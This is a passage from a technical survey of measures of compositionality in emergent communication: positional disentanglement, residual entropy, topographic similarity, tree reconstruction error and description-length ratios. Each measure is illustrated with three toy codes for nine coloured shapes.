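where the minimum is over all ways p of dividing up the positions. The scale runs in the opposite direction from posdis, with 0 for a compositional code and 1 for a code with no composition. Code 1 scores 0, Code 2 scores 0.65 and Code 3 scores 1. The code that gives the colour twice scores 0.5, because its messages leave the shape completely uncertain.

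Residual entropy also handles synonyms and check symbols well. Both variants of Code 1 score 0, because someone who sees the right positions can still work out each attribute with certainty, even though the sender had a choice of symbols in one variant and one symbol added no information in the other.

The difficulty is finding the best division. With 20 positions and five attributes, there are about 95 trillion ways to assign positions to attributes. Perkins (2021), in *Neural networks can understand compositional functions that humans do not*, replaces the search with a greedy method. It assigns each position to the attribute about which that position carries the most information, which takes only 100 calculations of mutual information in this example. Perkins then subtracts the remaining uncertainty from 1, so that a high score again means composition:

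HCE = 1 − (1/n) Σᵢ H(aᵢ | gᵢ) / H(aᵢ),

where gᵢ is the group that the greedy method has assigned to attribute i. HCE stands for human compositional entropy. Perkins chose the name because the measure looks for words placed side by side, possibly with their symbols rearranged, which he regards as the kind of composition that people can use.

Perkins motivates HCE partly by saying that posdis and bosdis require as many positions as attributes. This overstates the requirement for posdis. One of Chaabouni and colleagues' handwritten codes uses two positions for its first attribute and one for its second, and its posdis is 1 because each position depends on a single attribute. Looking at groups of positions is instead useful because it shows whether several positions together identify a value.

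But residual entropy, unlike posdis, does not check whether the group of positions that identifies one attribute also carries information about the others. When messages are long and there are few possible objects, a few positions may be enough to identify the whole object, including its colour. When Perkins ran the full search on codes with ten binary symbols for 25 inputs, every code scored a perfect 0, including holistic codes made of random messages. Five binary symbols have 32 patterns, enough to give each input its own, and the search could choose among many ways to divide the positions. With six positions, four symbols and 64 inputs, holistic codes scored 0.50 with the full search and 0.62 with the greedy method, well below the 1 that is supposed to indicate a complete lack of composition. A residual entropy of 0.5 is therefore hard to interpret without the scores of scrambled codes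 of the same size.

### Matching symbols to values

The measures described so far test for a link between symbols and whole attributes, such as colour. Others test for a link between a symbol and a single value, such as red, which is closer to a dictionary entry.

Bogin and colleagues call their version context independence. In their game, a speaker tells a listener how many objects of which colour to collect in a small grid world. They estimate which symbols go with which concepts (here, particular colours and numbers) using IBM model 1, an algorithm from machine translation that learns word correspondences from pairs of sentences without regard to word order. For each concept c, they find the symbol v_c that points to it most strongly. The score averages the product of two probabilities over the set C of concepts:

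CI = (1/|C|) Σ_c p(v_c | c) · p(c | v_c).

The first probability is low if the speaker uses several symbols for one concept, and the second is low if one symbol stands for several concepts. Only a one-to-one pairing of symbols and concepts gives a score of 1.

One of the trained codes scored 0.74. The speaker used symbol 7 in every message about yellow objects and symbol 2 in every message about red ones. Symbol 8 always meant blue, but the speaker switched to a separate symbol, 9, for three blue objects. The speaker also had a special symbol for three grey objects. Anyone with a list of the 15 messages could read this code easily and see where it was irregular.

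Synonyms also lower this score. If a speaker uses two words for red equally often, and uses neither for anything else, red contributes only 0.5. Code 1 cannot score above 0.5 because the letter a is associated equally strongly with red and circle when its position is ignored. The score also depends on the number of symbols and concepts, so Bogin and colleagues warn against comparing set-ups where these differ. An arbitrary but consistent code scored between 0.09 and 0.17 in three settings with different vocabularies and numbers of colours.

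Conflict count depends on each symbol's position. In *Catalytic Role Of Noise And Necessity Of Inductive Biases*, Kuciński, Kołodziej and colleagues (2021) pair each position with one attribute and define a symbol's principal meaning there as the value that occurs with it most often. A conflict is any use of the symbol for an input that doesn't have that value. The score is the number of conflicts under the pairing that gives the fewest, so lower is better. In Code 2, for example, the symbol *a* in first position occurs with red twice and blue once, so its principal meaning is red and its use for blue is one conflict. The whole code has 7 conflicts among its 18 symbols. Code 3 has 12, the most possible here, and Code 1 has none.

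Conflict count does not penalize synonyms, since two symbols can have the same principal meaning. But *Emergent Language* (2024), a survey of the field, points out that the measure assumes one position per attribute. It is undefined for Code 1 with a check symbol, and for codes with negation or with symbols whose meaning depends on context. Such codes are a problem for this view more generally. Korbak and colleagues found that most measures fail to detect composition when combining two meanings involves more than taking what they have in common.

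The table gives the scores of the three original codes and three variants of Code 1. Posdis uses the original formula.

| Code | Posdis (1 is best) | Bosdis (1 is best) | Residual entropy (0 is best) | Symbols in conflict (0% is best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Code 2: holistic | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.65 | 39% |
| Code 3: entangled but lawful | 0 | 0 | 1 | 67% |
| Code 1 with synonyms | 0.61 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
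| Code 1 with a check symbol | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| Separate letters, free order | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 33% |

Four of these six codes have a simple dictionary, and no column gives all four a perfect score. Residual entropy and conflict count handle synonyms well because they depend on what a reader can infer from a symbol. Context independence and the original posdis also depend on how predictable the sender's choice of symbol is. For someone who only wants to read the code, what they can infer from a symbol matters more.

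### Producing the dictionary itself

A score alone doesn't show what any symbol means. Carmeli, Belinkov and Meir (2024), in *Concept-Best-Matching*, object that researchers evaluate opaque codes with measures that are also opaque. Their method produces both a score and a table that translates symbols into known concepts. It weights each symbol-concept pair by the number of times the two occurred together, then uses the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the largest total weight. To calculate the score, they take the number of symbols or concepts in each example, whichever is larger, add these numbers over all examples, and divide the total weight by the sum. The score is at most 1.

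They tested it on a game in which the sender sees several targets that share a description, such as "red triangle", and the receiver has to pick out the objects that fit. In one setting with 17 concepts and one concept per description, the receiver's accuracy was 0.84, but the matching score was only 0.62. The score was lower because, as the table showed, the sender used only 11 symbols. The algorithm matched ten of them, so seven concepts had no symbol of their own.

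The method also divides the shortfall from a perfect score of 1 into ambiguities, where one symbol serves several concepts, and paraphrases, where a symbol is left over because its concept already has a match. In that setting, the score was 0.62, with 0.37 lost to ambiguities and 0.01 to paraphrases. A shortage of symbols did not always explain the ambiguities. In a harder game with 50 concepts and four per description, one sender used 64 different symbols, yet the score was 0.23, with 0.69 lost to ambiguities.

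This method fits the view most closely, but its one-to-one rule has drawbacks. A true synonym counts as a paraphrase and lowers the score. Code 1 could not get a perfect score unless the researcher treated "a in first position" and "a in second position" as different symbols, because its three letters can match only three of the six colours and shapes. The algorithm also returns the best available pairing, however bad, so it would produce a dictionary even for Code 3, and every entry would be wrong most of the time.

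All these methods need a list of the true features, and the scores can change completely if the list changes. Code 3 scores 0 on posdis when the features are colour and shape. If we instead describe the same nine objects by colour plus shape and colour minus shape (both modulo 3), each position stands for exactly one feature and posdis is 1. Kuciński and colleagues conclude that compositionality has to be defined relative to a set of features. A posdis of 0 therefore shows only that no position carries more information about one listed feature than about every other. The positions may still stand for features not on the list.

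Researchers may have no agreed list of features for realistic images. This is one reason Bailey and colleagues recommend that the field concentrate on two other tests, success on new combinations and topographic similarity. Topographic similarity compares distances between whole messages with distances between inputs, so nobody has to say what a particular symbol means.

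## The view that similar inputs should get similar messages

On this view, a code is compositional to the extent that its messages preserve the similarities among inputs. For example, a red triangle has more in common with a red square than with a green square, and the phrase "red triangle" shares a word with "red square" but none with "green square". Topographic similarity, or topsim, measures this as the rank correlation between the distances among inputs and the distances among their messages.

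Topsim doesn't require researchers to decide in advance whether to look for meaning in positions or in symbol counts. It also requires only distances between inputs, which are sometimes available when a list of attributes is not. In *The Cultural Evolution of Structured Languages in an Open‐Ended, Continuous World*, Carr, Smith and colleagues (2016) taught people invented words for randomly drawn triangles, had them label new triangles, and taught those labels to the next person. There are about six quadrillion possible triangles, and nothing divides them into types, so there are no attributes from which to compute posdis. Carr and colleagues instead compared the distances between labels with people's ratings of how different the triangles looked.

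### Computing the score

The calculation has four steps:

1. List every pair of inputs. With n inputs there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs.
2. Find the distance between the two inputs in each pair. On a grid, this is usually the number of attributes in which they differ, known as the Hamming distance.
3. Find the edit distance between the two messages.
4. Compute Spearman's rank correlation between the two lists of distances.

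If c(x) is the message for input x, then

topsim = ρ( d_input(x, y), d_edit(c(x), c(y)) ) over all pairs x ≠ y.

The nine coloured shapes form 36 pairs, of which 18 differ in one attribute and 18 in both. Codes 1, 2 and 3 use the same nine messages, which also form 18 pairs that are one edit apart and 18 that are two apart. The score is therefore k/9 − 1, where k is the number of pairs of shapes that differ in one attribute and have messages one edit apart.

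| Code | One-attribute pairs one edit apart | Two-attribute pairs one edit apart | Topsim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code 1 | 18 | 0 | +1 |
| Code 2: holistic | 7 | 11 | −0.22 |
| Code 3: entangled but lawful | 0 | 18 | −1 |

Code 3 gets the lowest possible score because it reverses the expected pattern. Its two symbols encode the sum and the difference of colour and shape, so changing only one attribute changes both symbols. The red circle (aa) and the red square (bc), for example, share no symbols. The red circle and the green triangle (ac) differ in both attributes but share their first symbol.

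Topsim averages exactly 0 over all 362,880 ways of assigning the nine messages to the nine objects, with a standard deviation of 0.19, so Code 2's score is unremarkable for an arbitrary code. Only 72 assignments score −1, all of them relabelled versions of Code 3. The same number score +1, so on this small grid a strongly negative score is as good a sign of a rule as a strongly positive one.

This negative score approaches zero as the grid grows. If each attribute has an odd number n of values, a code built like Code 3 scores −2/(n − 1), which is −0.5 for five values and −0.02 for 101. With 101 values, topsim cannot be used to distinguish a code with a two-line rule from a list of arbitrary labels.

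The standard significance test for a correlation would overstate the evidence that a score exceeds chance, because the pairs are not independent. Each of the nine objects belongs to eight pairs, so one odd message affects eight distances. Carr and colleagues used the Mantel test, which is the scrambling control described earlier, applied to distances.

### From simulated languages to neural networks

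Topsim comes from research on how human language evolved. The usual citation is Brighton and Kirby's 2006 paper, *Understanding Linguistic Evolution by Visualizing the Emergence of Topographic Mappings*. They point out that "large olive pike" and "large olive tench" share parts of their form and meaning, and that in much of language "nearby meanings tend to map to nearby signals". In their simulation, meanings and signals were points on two planes. Each learner saw a sample of the previous learner's meaning-signal pairs and worked out a signal for any new meaning from the three nearest meanings it had seen. Over many generations, an initially random mapping changed until neighbouring meanings had neighbouring signals.

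Brighton and Kirby showed this in pictures and did not compute a correlation, although the numerical measure already existed. In 2003, Smith, Kirby and Brighton had correlated Hamming distances between meanings with edit distances between signals in *Iterated Learning*. In their simulations, the correlation started near 0, and in many runs the languages became highly compositional within 50 generations. In *Learning biases and language evolution*, Smith traces the measure to work that Brighton published in 2000.

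Lazaridou, Hermann and colleagues (2018) extended the measure to deep neural networks in *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input*. Their first sender described 463 everyday concepts, such as cats and sofas, each given as a list of yes-or-no attributes like "has a tail". The researchers measured how alike two concepts were by cosine similarity, which is high when their lists overlap a lot. They reversed the sign of the correlation because a high similarity means a small distance.

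Topsim was 0.13 when messages had at most two symbols, 0.16 with at most five, and 0.26 with at most ten. These scores are low, but a permutation test showed that they were unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01). In the longest messages, 32% of mammals shared their first two symbols, and 36% of vehicles shared another pair. Topsim can detect this kind of regularity without researchers having to look specifically for a symbol for mammals.

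Scores were even lower, between 0.006 and 0.13, when the sender saw images of geometric objects. In one of these games, topsim was 0.06 although the sender used only five messages, which sorted the objects perfectly by colour. A person could interpret these messages using a list of five entries. The score was low because the distances between scenes also depended on shape, location and floor colour, which the messages did not convey. A low topsim may therefore mean that messages leave attributes out, even if they convey one consistently.

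Lazaridou and colleagues also found that a code can get a positive score without being useful. When they generated messages with untrained networks, whose receiver could only guess, similar concepts still got somewhat similar messages. Neural networks tend to turn similar inputs into similar outputs even with random weights. Scrambling the messages removes this effect as well as any learned structure, so a score can beat the scrambled baseline even if training contributed nothing. Comparing the score with that of an untrained sender better shows what training added.

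### How the choice of distance changes the score

To compute topsim, researchers have to choose one distance measure for inputs and another for messages. Bailey and colleagues list the choices in 26 studies. For messages, 24 studies used edit distance or appear to have done so. For inputs, 12 used cosine similarity or appear to have done so, ten used Hamming distance, and the other four used something else or more than one measure.

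On an ordinary attribute grid, the choice between cosine and Hamming distance does not affect the rank correlation. Every object has exactly one value per attribute, so each shared value raises the cosine similarity by the same amount. Both measures therefore put the pairs in the same order, which is all a rank correlation uses.

The choice does matter when the values are ordered. Suppose the colours and shapes in Code 1 were replaced by three sizes and three weights, and the input distance counted steps along each scale. Small and large would then be twice as far apart as small and medium, but the letters a, b and c would still be equally different. Topsim would drop from 1 to 0.78, although the code would be just as regular.

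Edit distance can also penalise a perfect code. If we add a third attribute to Code 1, with three values and its own slot, abc and bca describe objects with no attribute values in common, but their edit distance is only 2, as in the earlier example. Such cases lower the code's score to 0.94, whereas counting the positions that differ would give 1.

Other studies change the correlation or adjust for message length. *Deep neural networks and humans both benefit from compositional language structure* uses ten small languages that groups of people invented to describe shapes moving in various directions. It divides each edit distance by length, so one changed letter counts for more in a short label than in a long one. It also uses Pearson's correlation, which compares the distances themselves instead of their ranks. The ten languages score between 0.09 and 0.85. Because Pearson's version is differentiable,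 it can also be used in training. Bailey and colleagues report that Vithanage and colleagues did this, training networks partly to raise their own topsim. A high score after such training is weak evidence that communication alone would have produced the structure.

### Perfect codes that score below 1

Many channels have too few symbols to give each value its own symbol. Suppose Code 1 had to use only 0 and 1, and spelled a as 00, b as 01 and c as 11. Every colour and shape would still have a fixed spelling in a fixed place. But changing a single value could take one edit (a to b) or two (a to c), so topsim would be 0.78.

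With more attributes and longer spellings, the ceiling can be much lower. In *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization*, Anand, Chandrasekaran and Chaitanya (2026) had two different language models play a referential game, keeping the models' weights fixed while an optimiser rewrote their prompts. Each object was a string of four letters with eight possible values per letter. Each message had 12 binary symbols, exactly enough for three per letter. A code that gives every letter its own block of three symbols is perfectly compositional but scores only 0.497, because replacing one letter can change one, two or three symbols.

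They correct for this by dividing the code's score by the perfect code's score on the same objects. The models' code scored 0.472 and the perfect code 0.498, a ratio of 0.95. Without that comparison, a score of 0.472 would have made the models' code look only half structured.

The ratio depends on which code the researcher treats as perfect. In a second game, objects had three letters with six values each, and messages had eight binary symbols, one too few to give each letter its own block. The reference code there converts the object from a base-6 number to binary. It follows an exact rule but scores only 0.183, because changing one letter can flip symbols throughout the message. A ratio near 1 in this game would mean that a code preserves similarity about as weakly as the reference does. Anand and colleagues therefore never compare topsim across the two games.

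Another option is to measure edit distance between words instead of symbols. Bailey and colleagues describe two studies that report both versions. Treating 00, 01 and 11 as single words would bring the score for the binary version of Code 1 back to 1. For a learned code, however, researchers would first have to find where its words begin and end, and topsim was appealing because it did not require them to know how messages divide into parts.

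### Should topsim be the standard?

Topsim is the most common numerical measure of structure in the field. *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (2026), which presents a method for finding rules in learned codes, calls it widely used and takes a high score to mean that messages reflect the attributes of the images. In their May 2026 survey, Bailey and colleagues report that 26 of the 35 studies they compared used topsim, and 26 tested success on new combinations. They recommend concentrating on these two tests mainly because, as far as they know, no other measure has worked when researchers are unsure which concepts the inputs contain.

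They acknowledge that the usual formula penalises synonyms and free word order, and they propose a family of topsim measures that use different distances. For free word order, they suggest Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of distinct symbols that two messages share by the number of distinct symbols in the two combined. They know of no systematic study of how topsim behaves with such alternatives.

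The nine objects show that a researcher has to know already whether order matters in a code to pick the right version from a family of measures. The Jaccard version gives a perfect score of 1 to a code that has separate letters for colours and shapes and allows them in any order. But it cuts Code 1's score from 1 to 0.50, because it treats ab and ba as identical, although one is a red square and the other a green circle. A researcher who tries several versions and reports the highest score needs to do the same for scrambled codes, since the best of several scores will be higher by chance.

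*Discovering Properties of Inflectional Morphology in Neural Emergent Communication* (2025) introduces another variant of topsim, for codes that fuse attributes the way the English ending in "walks" marks person, number and tense at once. The variant treats two attributes as one combined attribute, computes topsim, repeats this for every pair of attributes and keeps the highest score. The paper also criticizes ordinary topsim for placing few restrictions on how researchers calculate the similarity of messages.

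A more basic complaint is that topsim gives little information about how a code composes. Chaabouni and colleagues added posdis and bosdis for this reason. *Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language* (2025) offers some evidence for the complaint. It splits messages into morphemes, the smallest recurring pieces with a meaning, and counts how many elements of meaning each piece carries. In the simplest kind of compositional code, each piece carries one. Across a range of learned codes, the paper found no obvious correlation between this count and topsim. However, differences between the codes could hide a real relation, because the highest topsim a code can reach depends on the size of the channel and the way values are spelled.

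*Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) argues that a high topsim score makes composition likely, even though a low score does not rule it out. This is reasonable when the inputs form a grid of independent attributes, but a high score does not guarantee that the messages are compositional. Suppose objects differ only in size, and a sender describes five sizes as 0000, 1000, 1100, 1110 and 1111. If input distance counts steps in size, topsim is 1, but with only one attribute, the messages have no separate features to combine.

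Intermediate scores are even harder to interpret. If we swap the messages of any two objects in Code 1, seven of the nine messages still follow the original rule, and topsim falls to 0.56. If we instead add the check symbol from the previous section, every message follows a rule, but topsim falls to 0.49. The code with two exceptions scores higher than the code with none, and a reader can't tell from either score whether there are exceptions to memorise.

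## The view that a rule should rebuild messages from their parts

Compositionality is a relation between the structure of the inputs and the structure of the messages. On the third view, the direct test is to write a rule that builds messages from parts, choose the parts that make the rule fit a code as well as possible, and see what it still gets wrong. For example, Code 1 with the messages of two objects swapped had a topsim of 0.56. If the rule joins one letter for the colour to one letter for the shape, and a researcher looks for the six letters that reproduce the most symbols, the best choice is the letters of the original Code 1. They rebuild seven messages perfectly and get two wrong, so the researcher finds both the rule and its exceptions.

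A code passes perfectly if the message for a combination equals the combination of the messages for its parts. Write f(x) for the message about input x, and suppose that x combines y and z, as a red triangle combines red and triangle. The condition is that a single operation * satisfies

f(x) = f(y) * f(z)

for every input. Mathematicians call a mapping with this property a homomorphism. The condition is hard to check on a learned code, because in most games the sender never describes "red" on its own, so nobody knows what f(red) is. Hardly any learned code meets the condition exactly, either.

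### Tree reconstruction error

Andreas (2019), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, handles both difficulties by treating the messages for the parts as unknowns and searching for the values that come closest to satisfying the condition. The error that remains is the tree reconstruction error, or TRE. The calculation has five steps:

1. For each input, the researcher supplies a derivation, a tree that shows how the input breaks down into primitives. The derivation of a red triangle is ⟨red, triangle⟩. For a scene with two objects, it could be ⟨⟨red, circle⟩, ⟨blue, square⟩⟩.
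2. Each message becomes a vector, for example with a block of zeros and a single 1 for each symbol. Each primitive gets a vector of the same size, whose values are unknown at first.
3. The researcher chooses a combining function, such as addition, and a distance δ between vectors.
4. An optimiser adjusts the primitives' vectors until the rebuilt messages are as close as possible to the real ones.
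5. The distance that remains for one input is the TRE of that input, and the average over all inputs is the TRE of the code.

If d is the derivation of x, and f̂(d) is the message that the rule builds from the best vectors, then

TRE = (1/n) Σₓ δ( f(x), f̂(d) ).

A TRE of zero means the homomorphism condition holds exactly. TRE has no fixed maximum because its upper limit depends on the distance function and the length of the messages.

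Plain addition gives the same total for "green square and blue triangle" as for "green triangle and blue square", because both contain the same four primitives. For messages about pairs of objects, Andreas therefore used the function Aθ + Bθ′, where θ and θ′ are the vectors to combine and A and B are matrices that the optimiser also learns. This function can move symbols to other positions in the message, but it cannot change which symbols they are.

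### Learning, human judgement and new combinations

Andreas also applied TRE to internal vectors. In one experiment, a network saw two pictures of coloured digits that shared a concept, such as "digit 8 on a black background", and had to decide whether a third picture shared it. According to one theory of deep learning, training first reduces error and then compresses the network's internal vectors, discarding information about the input. Andreas tested the hypothesis that the vectors become compositional during this compression phase. TRE and the mutual information between pictures and vectors rose and then fell together, with a correlation of 0.70 over ten runs. This fits the hypothesis, though Andreas points to known limitations in how such mutual information is computed. TRE was also low at the very start, when the vectors hardly distinguished one picture from another, so a low value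 alone does not show that the vectors are compositional.

A second experiment compared TRE with human judgement. Andreas learned vectors for English words and two-word phrases from 250 million words of news text, then rebuilt each phrase's vector by adding the vectors of its words. People had rated the phrases from 0 to 5 for how far the meaning follows from the words, with "gravy train" near the bottom and "graduate student" near the top. Phrases with a high TRE tended to have low ratings, though the correlation was modest (ρ = −0.34). As expected, the phrases with the lowest errors included "polo shirt" and "research project", and those with the highest included "lip service" and "nest egg".

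In the third experiment, Andreas trained 100 sender-receiver pairs to communicate about scenes of two objects with two attributes each, and kept a third of the possible scenes out of training. Pairs with a lower TRE had a smaller gap between their scores on familiar and new scenes (r = 0.50). But they also did worse overall (r = 0.57 between TRE and reward), largely because many codes with a low TRE were trivial. A sender that emits the same message for every scene has a TRE of zero, since any rule can rebuild a constant. TRE therefore makes sense only alongside a measure of how much the messages convey. Among the pairs that did well, two codes with different TREs (4.30 and 2.96) scored almost the same on new scenes (0.61 and 0.59).

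*Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026) later made the homomorphism condition part of training, penalising a language model when its internal representations broke the condition. The penalty reduced the violations and improved accuracy on inputs outside the training distribution (p = 0.023). This result concerns internal vectors, and a code of discrete symbols might behave differently.

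Andreas also proved a result that links this view to the previous one. If no input has a TRE above ε and distances are suitably scaled, the distance between two messages can exceed the distance between their inputs' derivations by at most 2ε. Similar inputs must therefore get similar messages. But even a perfectly rule-governed code may give very different inputs the same message. For example, a code that represents sums by their results gives 2 + 2 and 1 + 3 the same message.

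### Fitting a rule to the three codes

For the nine coloured shapes, we can use addition as the combining function and the sum of squared differences between vector entries as the distance. Code 1 then has no error. For example, the vector for red has a 1 for "a in first position", the vector for circle has a 1 for "a in second position", and their sum represents the message aa.

In Code 3, no colour or shape makes any symbol more likely than another, so the best vectors are the same for every colour and every shape. The rebuilt message is always one third a, one third b and one third c in both positions. The error in each position is (2/3)² + (1/3)² + (1/3)² = 2/3, so the error for the message is 4/3. No other assignment of the nine messages to the nine objects gives a higher error. Letting the optimiser learn the matrices A and B would not lower the error, because the result would still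 be a colour part plus a shape part.

A different combining function treats a, b and c as the numbers 0, 1 and 2 and adds them position by position, modulo 3. Suppose red, green and blue are aa, bb and cc, and circle, square and triangle are aa, bc and cb. A green triangle is bb plus cb. The first position gives 1 + 2 = 3, which wraps to 0, or a, and the second gives 1 + 1 = 2, or c, so the message is ac, as in the table. These six parts rebuild all nine messages exactly.

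| Code | Ordinary addition: squared error per message | Addition modulo 3: wrong symbols out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Code 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Code 2: holistic | 0.81 | 4 |
| Code 3: entangled but lawful | 1.33 | 0 |

With ordinary addition, TRE ranks the arbitrary Code 2 above the lawful Code 3, as posdis and topsim do. Code 3 scores as well as Code 1 if the addition is modular. The results also depend on how distance is measured. For messages, Andreas summed absolute differences instead of squared ones. With this distance, no additive fit to Code 3 beats a vector of zeros, which amounts to an empty message.

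Code 2 does surprisingly well in both columns even though it has no rule. Modular addition gets 14 of its 18 symbols right because six adjustable parts leave plenty of room to fit nine messages. The same happens with ordinary addition, where the average error over all assignments of the messages is 0.67, only half the maximum. TRE scores, like posdis scores, therefore need to be compared with those of scrambled codes.

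### If any rule is allowed, every code passes

Code 3 went from the worst possible score to a perfect one when the combining function changed. The researcher has to restrict this function in advance instead of letting the optimiser search for the best one. Andreas shows that if every input has its own derivation, a table of all the messages always brings the error to zero. Code 2 satisfied Frege's principle in the same way.

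Zadrozny, in *From compositional to systematic semantics* (1994), proved that the problem is general. Suppose every expression in a language, including the idioms, already has a meaning. Zadrozny gives each word a new meaning, which is a list containing the original meaning and one entry for every expression that can follow the word. The list for "high" has an entry for "wall" that gives the meaning of a high wall and an entry for "seas" that gives the open sea. Looking up "seas" in this list yields the right meaning, so "high seas" counts as compositional, and the original meanings can still be recovered. Requiring the meanings to be computable does not rule this out, because a computer that can work out the original meanings can also produce the lists.

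One reply is to allow only a limited class of functions. Zadrozny's example is the value of a numeral. If we split off the last digit, so that 750 becomes 75 and 0, the value is ten times the first part plus the second, which is a simple polynomial. If we split off the first digit instead, 75 becomes 7 and 5, while 750 becomes 7 and 50. The 7 counts for 70 in one case and 700 in the other, so the rule must depend on how many digits follow, and Zadrozny proves that no polynomial in the two values can give the right result. So if only polynomials are allowed, the same numerals with the same values are compositional under one way of splitting them but not the other.

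Under this reply, whether a code counts as compositional can depend on which functions are allowed, as it does for Code 3. That may be acceptable to people who want to read a code, since they can allow only functions they would recognise. But it is a serious limitation for someone who wants to know whether a network has found any rule at all. A researcher who had no reason to think of modular arithmetic would try addition and conclude that Code 3 has no structure.

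The other reply is to allow any function but penalize complexity, as Zadrozny does in a later chapter, *Minimum Description Length and Compositionality*. Under the minimum description length principle, the best theory is the one that minimizes the length of the theory plus the length of the data encoded with it. Zadrozny applied this to the 1,000 phrases formed from ten verbs and 100 nouns. All have regular meanings except "kick bucket", which means to die. A list of the phrases with their meanings takes 18,000 symbols, and meaning functions written as tables take about 30,000. A method that merges words into classes whenever that shortens the description ends with fewer than 300 symbols. The resulting description has a class of verbs, a class of nouns, a general rule for combining them and a separate rule for "kick bucket". The tables also satisfy Frege's principle, but they are about a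 hundred times as long. Zadrozny proposes to define compositional semantics as the simplest semantics that satisfies Frege's principle.

### A ratio of description lengths

Elmoznino and colleagues build a graded measure on the same idea. They use Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object. A list of a million ones has a low K because a short loop can print it, while a million random digits have a high K because the program has to contain them all. K(Z|W) is the length of the shortest program that produces Z given W as input.

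Let Z be the things that messages stand for and W the messages themselves. For a fixed code, the compositionality score is

C = K(Z) / K(Z|W), where K(Z|W) = K(f) + K(Z|W, f).

Here f is the function that decodes messages, K(f) is the length of its description, and the last term is the length of the extra description needed to correct its mistakes. A code scores high if there is a lot to express and a short decoding function recovers nearly all of it from the messages. If f is only a lookup table, its description is about as long as Z, and the score is close to 1, the minimum.

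TRE rebuilds messages from features, while this measure uses a program that recovers the inputs from the messages, as a reader would. The two measures therefore rate several codes differently. A sender that always emits the same message gets a perfect TRE but the minimum score on this measure, because its messages don't help the program recover the inputs. Synonyms hurt a code more under TRE. In the version of Code 1 with synonyms, no rule can predict which symbol the sender will pick, so TRE's squared error rises from 0 to 1, which is higher than the error for the arbitrary Code 2. This measure penalizes the synonyms only for making the dictionary longer.

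Under this definition, Code 3 scores high on a large grid, because its decoding rule takes two lines however large the grid is. But a short rule doesn't have to combine parts in any ordinary sense. A sender could number the objects and scramble the numbers with a simple cipher. The program that undoes the cipher would be short, so the code would score well, although its messages would look random to anyone without the program. People who want a code to be readable will find the definition too generous in such cases.

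No algorithm can compute K exactly, so Elmoznino and colleagues estimate K(Z|W) with prequential coding, which measures how quickly a neural network learns to decode the messages. The procedure describes the first object in full and trains a network on that one example. The network then assigns a probability p to the next object, given its message, and describing that object takes −log₂ p bits. The procedure retrains the network with each new example included and adds up the bits at the end. A regular code has a smaller total than an arbitrary one because only a regular code lets the network predict later objects from a few early examples.

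Elmoznino and colleagues tested this on a game with 64 objects, each with two attributes of eight values. Messages had two symbols from a vocabulary of eight, so a code could use one symbol for each attribute. They trained some pairs of networks in the ordinary way and others by iterated learning, in which new learners repeatedly learn the existing code. They then collected 50 messages for each object. The ordinary codes scored 1, and the researchers conclude that these codes were entirely arbitrary. The codes from iterated learning had much shorter descriptions and higher scores. Topsim ranked the two groups in the same order, but the researchers argue that their own scores can also be interpreted in absolute terms.

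Naming one of 64 objects takes 6 bits, so K(Z) is 64 × 6 = 384 bits if each object is counted once. A table for an arbitrary code has 64 entries of 6 bits each, which is also 384 bits and gives a ratio of 1. A code with one slot per attribute needs only 16 entries of 3 bits, or 48 bits, so its ratio would be about 8, ignoring the small, fixed number of bits needed to state the rule. If K(Z) instead covered all 3,200 objects in the collected pairs, it would be 19,200 bits, and even an arbitrary code would score about 50 with the same table. Scores from different experiments are therefore comparable only if repetitions are counted in the same way.

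The conclusion that the ordinary codes were entirely arbitrary is also too strong, because prequential coding gives only an upper limit on the description length, and a better method might find a shorter description. A score of 1 means that this network found no rule that shortened the description. A small network could need most of the table to learn a modular rule like the one behind Code 3, and the estimate would then be low for a code whose true score is high. In practice, the estimate therefore also restricts the functions considered to those the chosen network learns easily.

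Elmoznino and colleagues also tested the definition on artificial representations, generated from known programs so that they could calculate every term. In one test, they built vectors by looking up each word of a sentence in a table and joining the results. The score rose as they divided the same vector among more words, whereas topsim fell. The score dropped when the table had entries for groups of words instead of single words, as in a language full of idioms. In another test, the score fell as they added grammatical rules. These results match their intuitions about composition but don't show that the estimates are accurate, because the tests involved no estimation.

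Researchers tested the score on human languages. They machine-translated English photo captions into French, Spanish, German and Japanese, and used a multilingual model's sentence vectors as the meanings. All five languages scored nearly the same, with Japanese slightly ahead, while topsim was near zero for most of them and −0.2 for Japanese. The researchers assumed that all five languages are equally expressive, so they could compare only the denominators of the scores. Machine translations of the same captions are also likely to be more alike than texts that speakers of those languages would write.

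A second form of the definition needs no messages. It looks for the symbol strings that best compress a set of vectors and then calculates the same ratio, so it could be used to test whether a network's internal vectors are compositional. The researchers sketch how an autoencoder with discrete symbols could estimate this ratio, but they did not try it. *Towards a Formal Theory of Representational Compositionality* (Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2025), the version they published at a machine-learning conference, keeps the central idea that a compositional representation is expressive and also a simple function of parts.

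In an August blog post, Elmoznino (2025) proposes a different definition, which he says goes further. Data are compositional, relative to a division into parts, if the model that best compresses the whole is not easy to derive from the models that best compress the parts. For example, suppose each half of a computer program calculates the length of a vector once. A separate function for this would shorten the whole program but neither half alone. Two unrelated halves don't qualify, because the best model of the whole puts their two models side by side. Two halves with exactly the same structure don't qualify either. The definition can also be applied to parts of parts, so it suits nested structures better than a single ratio does. Elmoznino says that he has no experiments and that the quantity can only be estimated, so its value for learned codes is still unknown.

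### Learning the rule from messages and testing it on new ones

Testing a rule on held-out messages is another defence against the triviality problem, because a lookup table can reproduce the messages it contains but cannot predict any others. Suppose a researcher sees only the five messages for the red objects and the circles, works out the parts under addition modulo 3, and predicts the other four messages. For Code 3, all four predictions are correct. For Code 2, the same procedure gets only two of the eight symbols right, slightly below chance, although the rule got 14 out of 18 right when it was fitted to every message.

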